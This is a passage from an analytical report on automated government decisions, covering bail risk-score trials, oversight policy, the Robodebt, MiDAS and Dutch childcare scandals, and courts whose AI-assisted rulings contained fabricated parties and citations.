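Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan, in 2024, studied the same data with weaker assumptions than earlier work about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Results improved when an algorithm decided the cases where those mistakes occurred, but having it decide every case could be better or worse than leaving them all to the judges, depending on how much weight one gives to avoiding jailing people compared with preventing misconduct.

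### Two trials of the same score

Those simulations assume that judges follow the model's recommendations, but in practice judges can disregard them. The first randomised field trial of how a risk score affects judges took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the same score that June Rodgers sued over in New Jersey. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a violent crime. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation about bail. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

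Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. They counted it as an error to release someone without cash bail who was later rearrested, or to require cash bail from someone who would not have been rearrested without it. They couldn't observe the second kind of error directly, since nobody knows what a person would have done without bail, but they could still work out whether showing the score changed the total number of errors.

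Suppose 2,000 defendants are randomly divided into two groups of 1,000, so that both should contain about the same number of people who would be rearrested if released. Without the score, judges release 750 people, and police rearrest 150 of them. With the score, judges also release 750, but police rearrest only 140. The judges with the score have made ten fewer bad releases. They have also released ten more people who stayed out of trouble, 610 instead of 600, so they must have demanded bail needlessly from ten fewer. That makes 20 fewer errors in all, which we can count without knowing which of the people asked for bail would have been rearrested if released.

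In the real data, showing judges the score made no statistically significant difference to their errors. Following the score automatically would have led to more needless cash bail than the judges' decisions did. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues reported that the score alone was also worse than judges at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. They also tested the language model Llama 3, which was harsher than the judges too. But Llama 3 is now an old model, and it saw only the PSA's inputs. The data are interim, covering about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method.

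A larger trial in Utah seems at first to contradict this one. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. These judges were much harsher than the score, and they demanded cash bail less often when they saw the score.

The case counts and percentages in the two papers imply roughly these rates:

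| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score favoured release without bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge released without bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge and score agreed | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The score indicated release about equally often in both places, but it looked harsh compared with the judges in Wisconsin and lenient compared with those in Utah. Saying that an algorithm is harsher or more lenient than people therefore means little unless we know which people.

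The table also shows how agreement rates can overstate deference. Dane County's judges agreed with the score in 76 percent of cases when they saw it and 70 percent when they didn't, so at most a small part of the agreement came from the score. An agency that reports only how often its officials accept a recommendation leaves out the more useful number, which is how often they would have reached the same result without it.

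### When judges overrule the score

Reviewers are useful only if they overrule the right cases. If Nevada's drafting software just met its 90 percent target, ten drafts in 100 would be wrong. A referee who reversed ten drafts at random would on average correct one error and introduce nine, raising the total from ten to 18.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. They used the random assignment of cases to judges to account for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues suggest that these judges made better use of information the algorithm lacked and reacted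 less to striking events.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were more reluctant to release people accused of violence against an adult, while the weaker ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though an out-of-state address predicted little. The sample had only 62 judges, so the successful 10 percent is about six people. Even so, the study is some of the best evidence that human judges can add something to a score, but that most do not.

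This does not necessarily conflict with the Wisconsin results, because a bail decision involves both ranking defendants by risk and deciding how many to release. An algorithm can rank defendants well even if the local formula used with it demands bail from too many of them. Judges in Dane County outperformed the score mostly by being more lenient, so we can infer little about whether they could identify the dangerous defendants. The studies also cover different courts and tools.

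Overruling algorithms has caused other problems in sentencing. Virginia introduced a risk score to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges often departed from the score. Judges were more lenient than it advised towards some groups, depending on age, employment and marriage, but gave Black defendants longer sentences. In a simulation, always following the score reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. That estimate assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, an assumption Kleinberg and colleagues worked hard to avoid.

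Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright thinks this is because, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the official advice is less exposed to blame than one who ignored it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) build a mathematical model of the same problem, in which a recommendation becomes a default and departing from it has a downside for the decision-maker.

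The evidence on automation bias is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that courts show no sign of general over-reliance. In Virginia, the score's influence declined over time. But a judge can ignore good advice in one case and follow bad advice in another, and an average would hide both mistakes.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

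Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this inability to tell good advice from bad undermines regulation that relies on human oversight. Green, a University of Michigan researcher, collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasized that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that nearly all of them assume that people can check the algorithms.

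He thinks the evidence shows the opposite, that people often fail to do the job these policies assign to them. They often miss a problem when the system gives no warning, and follow its advice even when other information contradicts it. Police in London, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges have tended to make the opposite error, overruling recommendations to release defendants, and doing so more often when the defendant was Black.

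Green also finds the usual remedies inadequate. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and experts show it too. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it's wrong. In one experiment, people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its errors. Green also sees a near-contradiction in the policies. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials, then ask the same officials to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

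Green's favourite example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult COMPAS risk scores at sentencing as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green asks what purpose the score serves if judges may use it only when it doesn't change the sentence.

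The other half of his argument is political. He says that once a policy promises that a person will check the system's output, agencies can buy systems that nobody would trust on their own. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm's precision, then described it as a "second opinion" when people objected. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee, much as Elish describes.

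Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task, and give evidence that people can oversee it and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The public would then review the case, and the agency would need approval to go ahead. Nevada would have to show that its referees catch the errors, not just that they sign every ruling.

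This criticism seems right about rules that require only a signature, but it is weaker against people who decide for themselves, because most of Green's evidence concerns people reacting to a machine's answer. He also cites a contrary case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overruled many of an algorithm's errors. His own remedy would need testing too. A public hearing might stop an agency from buying a bad system, but it wouldn't have found the error in Catherine Taylor's background check.

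### Scores are easier to check than drafts

Nearly all of this research concerns scores and short recommendations. A referee who reviews a language model's draft instead reads an account of what happened, and can find out what it omits only by reading the testimony. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi exclude document drafting from their review, so their reassuring conclusion about over-reliance doesn't extend to Nevada's referees.

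It might help to have people commit to a preliminary answer before they see the algorithm's. Green describes experiments with scores in which people who had to do this did better, and Quebec's checklist for judges is based on the same idea. Giving a preliminary answer is much less work than writing the whole ruling, but it may capture part of the benefit, since a referee who has already written "sent home by the manager" will notice when the draft says the cook quit.

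Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval when an employee overrules the algorithm. This may prevent careless overrides, but if agreeing takes only one click, the extra work gives a tired official a good reason to agree. An agency that wants honest review would have to ask for reasons whether the official agrees or disagrees.

Nevada could test these arrangements on old appeals, without putting any claimant at risk. It could plant errors in the drafts and randomly assign its referees to three groups. One group would see the draft immediately, one would record their own result before seeing it, and one would work without it. The agency would count the errors each group caught, the good findings they made worse and the minutes they took, none of which can be learned from a 90 percent score for the software alone.

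### What a rearrest rate leaves out

Bail research relies on what courts and police record. A missed court date is fairly clear, but an arrest depends on where police patrol and whom they stop, and many crimes never lead to one. A model that predicts arrests well may partly be predicting police behaviour.

Even a perfect forecast of rearrest wouldn't be enough to decide whether to require cash bail. Two defendants might have the same predicted risk of committing a crime if released, but bail would keep one out of trouble while the other would offend whatever the judge did. The judge has a reason to require bail only for the first. For a third defendant, bail might make things worse, for example if he can't pay, spends a week in jail and loses his job. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would take account of what is likely to happen under each option. They set out the framework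 but haven't built such a score for courts to use.

The results also depend on how bad each kind of mistake is considered to be. Statisticians can show how the results change with these weights, but they can't choose the weights for everybody else. In Dane County, judges clearly beat the score only if one needless demand for cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive. Many people would think the new crime was worse, and for them the trial doesn't settle whether judges or the score did better. In Utah, the case for showing judges the score grows stronger the more one dislikes cash bail.

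Judges also have legitimate aims other than preventing misconduct. Wisconsin law, for example, tells them to consider a defendant's ties to the community. If a judge releases a single mother of three who is slightly more likely than average to miss court, and the woman then misses it, the release counts as an error in the data. But the judge may have known the risk and thought the children mattered more. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a place where the law limits what judges may consider. The problem is much worse in sentencing, where a judge must also think about what the offender deserves. In a study that counts only rearrests, a judge who cares about other things will look like a bad forecaster.

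Results also depend on who is judging. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigned Dane County cases to simulated judges with various biases and examined how the measured effect of showing the score would change. Evidence from Utah shows the same dependence among real judges.

None of these methods is easy to apply to the hotel cook's appeal. Researchers can check whether a released defendant came to court, but nothing that happens after the hearing will show whether the cook quit. If Nevada assigned appeals at random, researchers could learn whether one referee believes employers far more often than another, or whether referees refuse more people when they are given a draft, but they still wouldn't know which refusals were wrong.

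## Case histories of automated government decisions

Official inquiries and lawsuits can sometimes establish which decisions were wrong, because investigators and lawyers can demand internal documents and question officials under oath. They are good at showing how harm came about, but they can't show how often automation goes wrong, because they usually begin only when someone suspects a failure. Three of the best-documented failures happened in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands.

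### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of being overpaid benefits. Its scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, compared the earnings people reported to the department with those their employers reported to the tax office. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the department told people to go online and explain any difference. If someone didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had named. It then counted an overpayment for any fortnight in which this average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit.

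Suppose a shop assistant earns A$13,000 between July and December, the first half of Australia's financial year. She then loses her job, claims benefits until the end of June and correctly reports no earnings. For simplicity, assume her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$1,000 | A$0 |
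| What the software assumed | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she supposedly should not have had | None, as she claimed none | A$200 |

Over 13 fortnights, the software finds a debt of A$2,600, and the department could add a 10 percent penalty. She owes nothing.

If her employer had told the tax office that she worked only from July to December, averaging would have given the right answer. But employers didn't have to specify a period shorter than the financial year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the royal commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unreliable for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

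Robodebt's software also sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name appeared in two forms. Fixing these faults would not have helped the shop assistant, because the averaging worked as the department intended. The law based benefits on what a person actually received each fortnight, so the policy itself was unlawful.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Robodebt's planners wanted 866,857 reviews, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. The expected savings therefore depended on keeping staff out of the process, and the department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters. By September 2016 the department was sending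 20,000 letters a week. According to its own figures from January 2017, 76 percent of people who had gone through the online system had debts based on income averaging.

The older process relied on employees, who didn't need to be licensed professionals, to find out what someone had earned before raising a debt. Because they worked slowly, they also limited how many people a bad policy could reach. But bringing staff back wouldn't have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme in which employees still used the tax data to raise a debt if nobody replied, and an official who has to apply that rule will produce the same false debt as the software.

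### Lawyers who warned and lawyers who went along

The government had heard about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. Yet the proposal sent to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was needed.

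The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme wouldn't involve averaging. It also concluded that competent independent legal advice would very likely have prevented Cabinet from approving the scheme without a change in the law.

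By early 2017, the press was running many stories about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining the scheme. A Social Services lawyer then advised that averaging was allowed "as a last resort", without citing any statute or case. She later said she had felt pressure to supply a justification. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the system met the legal requirements. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, drafted advice to the contrary. The department paid for the draft but did not have it finalised or act on it.

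These lawyers all had the kind of licence that is supposed to help a professional resist an employer, and some gave correct warnings. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, still found the in-house lawyers "remarkably passive" (Neilson, 2023, *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). Unlike someone who authors a decision, they only advised, so managers could ignore them or look for another opinion. If each debt had needed a lawyer's own reasoned decision, some lawyers would probably have refused, though the advice given under pressure in 2017 suggests that others would have found a way to agree.

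Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal weighed individual Robodebt cases and wrote reasons for their decisions. A number of them set debts aside because averaging alone couldn't prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other people with the same problem couldn't easily find out about them.

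Two people then took their cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019, while those cases were pending, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data couldn't establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a further A$1.751 billion in debts.

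The victims have also won compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June a judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 people, or A$3,800 each on average. It puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. Compensation can't make up for everything, since some people went without food and others died by suicide. The government planned to pay the settlement before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

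Few individuals faced consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but it reports sanctions against only the four who still worked there. These ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it didn't have enough admissible evidence. Both had already retired. A licence might have made a difference here, because a professional body can sometimes discipline people after they leave the job.

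The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and none would require a person to decide each case. It wanted agencies to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could check them, and the tribunal to publish important rulings. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who criticised the scheme's legality early on, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the later reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes.

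### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made the more serious accusation of fraud. In 2013 it introduced MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), a US$47 million system that decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Claimants who sued over it described a rule much like Robodebt's. They said the software spread a worker's earnings for a quarter over all its weeks, then flagged the worker for possible fraud if they had reported no income for one of those weeks. The system sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't answer in time.

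A debt can result from an honest mistake, but fraud depends on what a person knew and intended. Failing to answer questions is poor evidence of either, particularly if the person never saw them. The Michigan AFL-CIO, a union federation, says in *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home* that the system sent its messages to obscure online accounts, often after six months or more.

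Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records showing that MiDAS also had a major problem importing data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed. The system ran for almost two years without active human oversight.

The 93 percent in that headline covers only the cases the state reviewed. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent. The rate among the other 31,206 could have been quite different.

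Robert Charette, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2018, described a later and fuller review that allowed a more useful comparison. The agency had wrongly found fraud in 85 percent of the 40,195 cases that MiDAS decided alone, and in 44 percent of the 22,589 cases in which employees had some involvement. This wasn't an experiment, so the cases that reached an employee may have been different to begin with. Still, human involvement was a poor safeguard if 44 percent of those fraud findings were wrong.

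There were early signs that something was wrong. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that people appealed. People who appeal tend to have better cases than those who don't, but a manager who saw that figure should still have stopped the system while finding out why it was so low. The agency said it would have employees double-check MiDAS's findings from autumn 2015. State auditors then criticised how poorly the agency explained its accusations, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

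The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state moved the agency's director to "special projects" in January 2017. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in the claimants' lawsuit against the state that people could seek money for violations of their constitutional rights. If the state violates those rights, "it is liable for the harm it causes", Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote, in a passage quoted by the AI Incident Database.

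The eventual settlement was worth US$20 million and covered about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That is a small share of those MiDAS falsely accused. One reason is that an earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*). By that date, MiDAS had been running for well over a year.

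An employee who telephoned claimants and had time to listen would have caught many of these mistakes, whether or not the employee was a lawyer. A lawyer might have added something on the question of intent, since lawyers learn that a false statement isn't fraud unless the person knew it was false. That supports having a lawyer approve the rule before the agency uses it. Having a lawyer write all 62,784 decisions would have addressed the same problem but cost much more.

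### Dutch parents and the judges who agreed

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the hardest of the three cases to reconcile with the view that licensed human authors would prevent such harm, because humans, including judges, took part at nearly every stage.

Dutch parents receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare and pay the rest themselves. The tax authority, which runs the scheme, interpreted the rules as all-or-nothing. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €11,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and she can prove she paid €900 of her €1,000 share, but no more. The authority could demand the entire €10,000 back. If it thought she was to blame, it could also refuse her an ordinary repayment plan.

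Software helped choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model, in use from 2013, that gave applications a risk score and treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An employee then examined the high-scoring applications but received no explanation of the scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory. The all-or-nothing rule did not come from the model, however, and officials on special anti-fraud teams also chose targets themselves. They stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agencies those parents used.

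Parents could appeal to judges, who were trained lawyers and gave written reasons. For years, the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule. It did not change its position until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. The court later acknowledged that it had upheld the strict rule for too long.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen later became the junior minister in charge of compensation.

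Dutch law generally requires people to object to the agency before going to court. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, notes that legal scholars see this objection process as a good way to catch errors in automated decisions early. It failed here partly because the authority left objections unanswered for long periods, as the National Ombudsman found in 2017. Journalists, two persistent members of parliament and the parents' own lawyers did more than the objection process to expose the scandal.

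In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month, although the prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, but the data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

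Removing nationality from the model would have made the choice of targets fairer, but it would not have helped a parent who owed €100 and had to repay €10,000. Helping that parent required a different interpretation of the law, and the judges and officials responsible for interpreting it took years to adopt one.

### Facts that software can check

De Bellis reports that Estonia allows an agency to automate an order only if software can verify the conditions for making it. This rule distinguishes well between the schemes that failed and those that work. Annual tax data can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and an unanswered questionnaire can't show that someone meant to cheat.

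Austria's family allowance is an acceptable use of automated decisions. Since 2015, many parents have received it after a birth without applying. The registry office sends the details to the tax administration, whose software checks official records to see whether the family qualifies. If information is missing, the tax administration asks the parents for it. Having an official consider each claim would add little except delay. The software also reduces the number of people who miss out on money because they never fill in the form, a harm that inquiries rarely examine. Mistakes do less damage here too, because an eligible family that the software misses can still apply.

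A government can also make a fact easy to check by changing the rule, but this has its own dangers. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) discusses Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. To allow automatic calculation, its regulations counted the pay a claimant actually received in each monthly period. If a claimant's usual payday was close to the end of the period and fell on a weekend or public holiday, their employer might pay them on a different day. Two months' salaries could then be counted in one period, sharply reducing their benefit.

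The software did not malfunction, and the calculation followed the regulations. The government argued that a simple rule was important for calculating millions of awards. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it was irrational not to make an exception for these claimants. Philip Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, uses the case to illustrate how governments may oversimplify a policy to automate it. A caseworker bound by the same regulations would have had to make the same deduction.

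### Windrush, without an algorithm

Officials can do this kind of damage without software. People who had settled in Britain from the Caribbean and other Commonwealth countries before 1973 had a right to stay, but many had never needed papers to prove it. As immigration law tightened, Home Office caseworkers demanded evidence of decades of residence, often official documents for every year. People who couldn't supply it lost jobs, homes and medical care. The Home Office later identified 164 people from the Caribbean whom it might have wrongly detained or removed from the country. Wendy Williams, who led an independent review, concluded in 2020 that the harm had been foreseeable and avoidable.

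This closely resembles Robodebt. Both governments made people prove something about their distant past and treated a lack of records as proof against them. An Australian government website had told benefit recipients to keep payslips for only six months. The Home Office had destroyed old landing cards that might have helped some people show when they arrived. Both departments were under political pressure to produce results, and their staff had little reason to give anyone the benefit of the doubt. Software let Australia reach far more people much faster, but it did not cause the cruelty.

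### Australia after Robodebt

Two more recent Australian cases concern discretion. The first involves an employment programme that can cancel the payments of jobseekers who don't meet requirements such as applying for work. In April 2022 the law changed to give decision-makers a choice about whether to cancel, so they had to consider a person's circumstances first. The system went on cancelling payments as before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that 964 people had lost their payments in this way before the government paused the cancellations in 2024. The software's rule became unlawful when the law changed. Officials who had to give reasons for each cancellation might have missed the change too, but any one of them who had read the new law could have raised the alarm.

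The second concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for the support of hundreds of thousands of disabled Australians. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported a plan to have a computer program generate their budgets. A trained assessor would interview each person with a standard questionnaire, and the program would calculate a budget from the answers. Supporters of this method can fairly say that planners have treated similar people very differently. But according to the report, staff would have no discretion to change the result, and the appeals tribunal could no longer alter people's plans itself.

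A licensed health professional might accurately record that a man needs help getting out of bed, yet have no say in how many hours of help he gets. If the formula gave that need too little weight, the error would affect everyone like him, as the error in Robodebt's averaging affected people with uneven earnings. Tribunal members could at least cancel an individual's false Robodebt, but under the plan as reported, they could send the man back for another assessment, and the same program would calculate his budget again.

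## Courts that have used AI to write rulings

Robodebt's software applied one bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people. A court that misuses a language model usually produces one flawed ruling at a time, but that ruling is issued under the name of a judge whom the parties trusted to read it. The best-documented example is a federal case in Mississippi, where the judge had nearly forty years' experience.

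### The Mississippi order

In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and several organisations sued, arguing among other things that it violated their right to free speech. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, which lasts until the court can hold a fuller hearing.

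*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record. The order also said that three colleges had already cancelled programmes because of the law, but gave no evidence. It presented phrases such as "critical race theory" as quotations from the act, which doesn't contain them.

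The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The next day, the court replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version, still dated 20 July. Vance and Bose (2025), in *AI ruling?*, couldn't find a 1974 appeal that the corrected order cited, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The appeals court later confirmed that no such case exists.

The state then asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket so the public could see what he had replaced. He refused, and ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports that he relied on a rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes. Later in August he granted a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked parts of the law until the end of the case.

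Wingate gave an explanation only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask whether AI had played a part. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket, and that his chambers had mistakenly docketed the resulting early draft before anyone gave it the usual checks. He said he had used "clerical" to mean a failure to confirm facts, not an error in the legal reasoning or the result. He also said that a second clerk would now review every draft before he saw it, and that his staff would attach a printout of every case cited.

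This explains the first order much better than the second. The corrected order still cited *Cousins*, although the court had prepared it after a warning from the state's lawyers, which suggests that posting the wrong draft wasn't the only problem. Reporters had questioned the citation in July, but Wingate didn't mention it in October. He also didn't say whether he had read the first draft, or whether he had decided to block the law before the clerk opened Perplexity. Without those facts, nobody outside his chambers can tell how much of the order he wrote.

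At the appeals court hearing on 31 August 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, accepted that the matter was serious but argued that the decision to block the law hadn't come from AI (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). That is plausible, because a judge can conclude that a law is too vague and leave a clerk to fill in the background. But Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeal judges asked how the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. If Wingate read the draft before deciding, he may have believed that three colleges had already cancelled programmes, and so thought an order was more urgent than it was.

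### What the appeals court punished

On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the district court to give the case to a different judge. The fabrications were in an earlier restraining order, not the injunction, as ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) points out. The majority also thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, so it might well have vacated the injunction even if no one in his chambers had used AI. The panel didn't decide whether the law is constitutional, and left that question to the new judge with ten pages of instructions.

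The court responded most directly to the false orders by reassigning the case to a new judge. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that the court applied both of its tests for this rare step and found that the case met each one. Under one, the court considers whether the judge could set aside views he has already expressed, whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice, and how much work the change would waste. Under the other, it considers whether a reasonable observer might doubt the judge's impartiality. Like the immunity factors in *Phillips v. Parlade*, neither test depends on who wrote the order.

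Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the proceedings "a botch job". He also wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law to suit a policy agenda. Smith was sarcastically treating the use of AI as the lesser fault, but for anyone who thinks that judges must author their decisions, letting software choose how to read the law would be at least as bad as misreading it oneself. One colleague joined Smith's opinion in full, while the third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the paragraph that vacated the injunction and reassigned the case.

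The court imposed no sanction on Wingate, though lawyers who file invented citations can face fines and referral to the bar. In the same month that Wingate issued his order, a federal judge in Colorado ordered two attorneys to pay thousands of dollars over an AI-written filing. Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Vance and Bose that a judge can demand explanations from an attorney but not the reverse. She predicted that the truth would probably stay hidden unless an appellate court demanded it. A senator eventually got Wingate to answer, but senators are more likely to take an interest in a dispute over DEI than in an eviction.

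The sanction would also have to address the actual fault. Wingate's new checks should catch invented cases, but they don't ensure that he has weighed the evidence himself. If his chambers had run the usual checks in July and caught the errors, the court would have issued a corrected AI draft, and the parties would probably never have known that AI was used.

### False text, secrecy and missing judgment

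Wingate's critics could object that the order contained falsehoods, that the court hid how the falsehoods got there, or that no person had done the judging. Other cases help separate these complaints.

In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion after a litigant pointed out errors in it, on the same day that Wingate withdrew his order. A law school intern had used ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. The case is mainly about false content, and the usual remedy for that is to withdraw the ruling, check it and issue it again. The remedy would be the same if an intern had made up the quotations without AI.

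In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge issued a ruling based on nonexistent cases without personally using AI. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, which is common practice in American courts, and the judge signed it. The state's Court of Appeals threw the order out and fined the lawyer. A judge who signs the winning side's draft without checking it has a weaker claim to be its author than one who signs a clerk's draft, because the clerk works for the judge.

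Correcting a ruling's text isn't always enough. Quebec's Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award that relied on invented sources. Deleting them would have left little to support the result, so somebody had to decide the dispute again. The invented sources were also evidence that nobody had properly worked out the reasons.

An Argentine case comes closest to a pure dispute about authorship. In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, in the province of Chubut, annulled a man's robbery conviction because the trial judge had left a chatbot's reply in his written reasons. The reply introduced a re-edited section, without citations and "ready to copy and paste". The appeal judges objected that they couldn't check how the trial judge had reasoned or tell whether he had handed over part of the decision. They didn't need to find an invented case to annul the conviction, and they ordered a new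 trial before a different judge.

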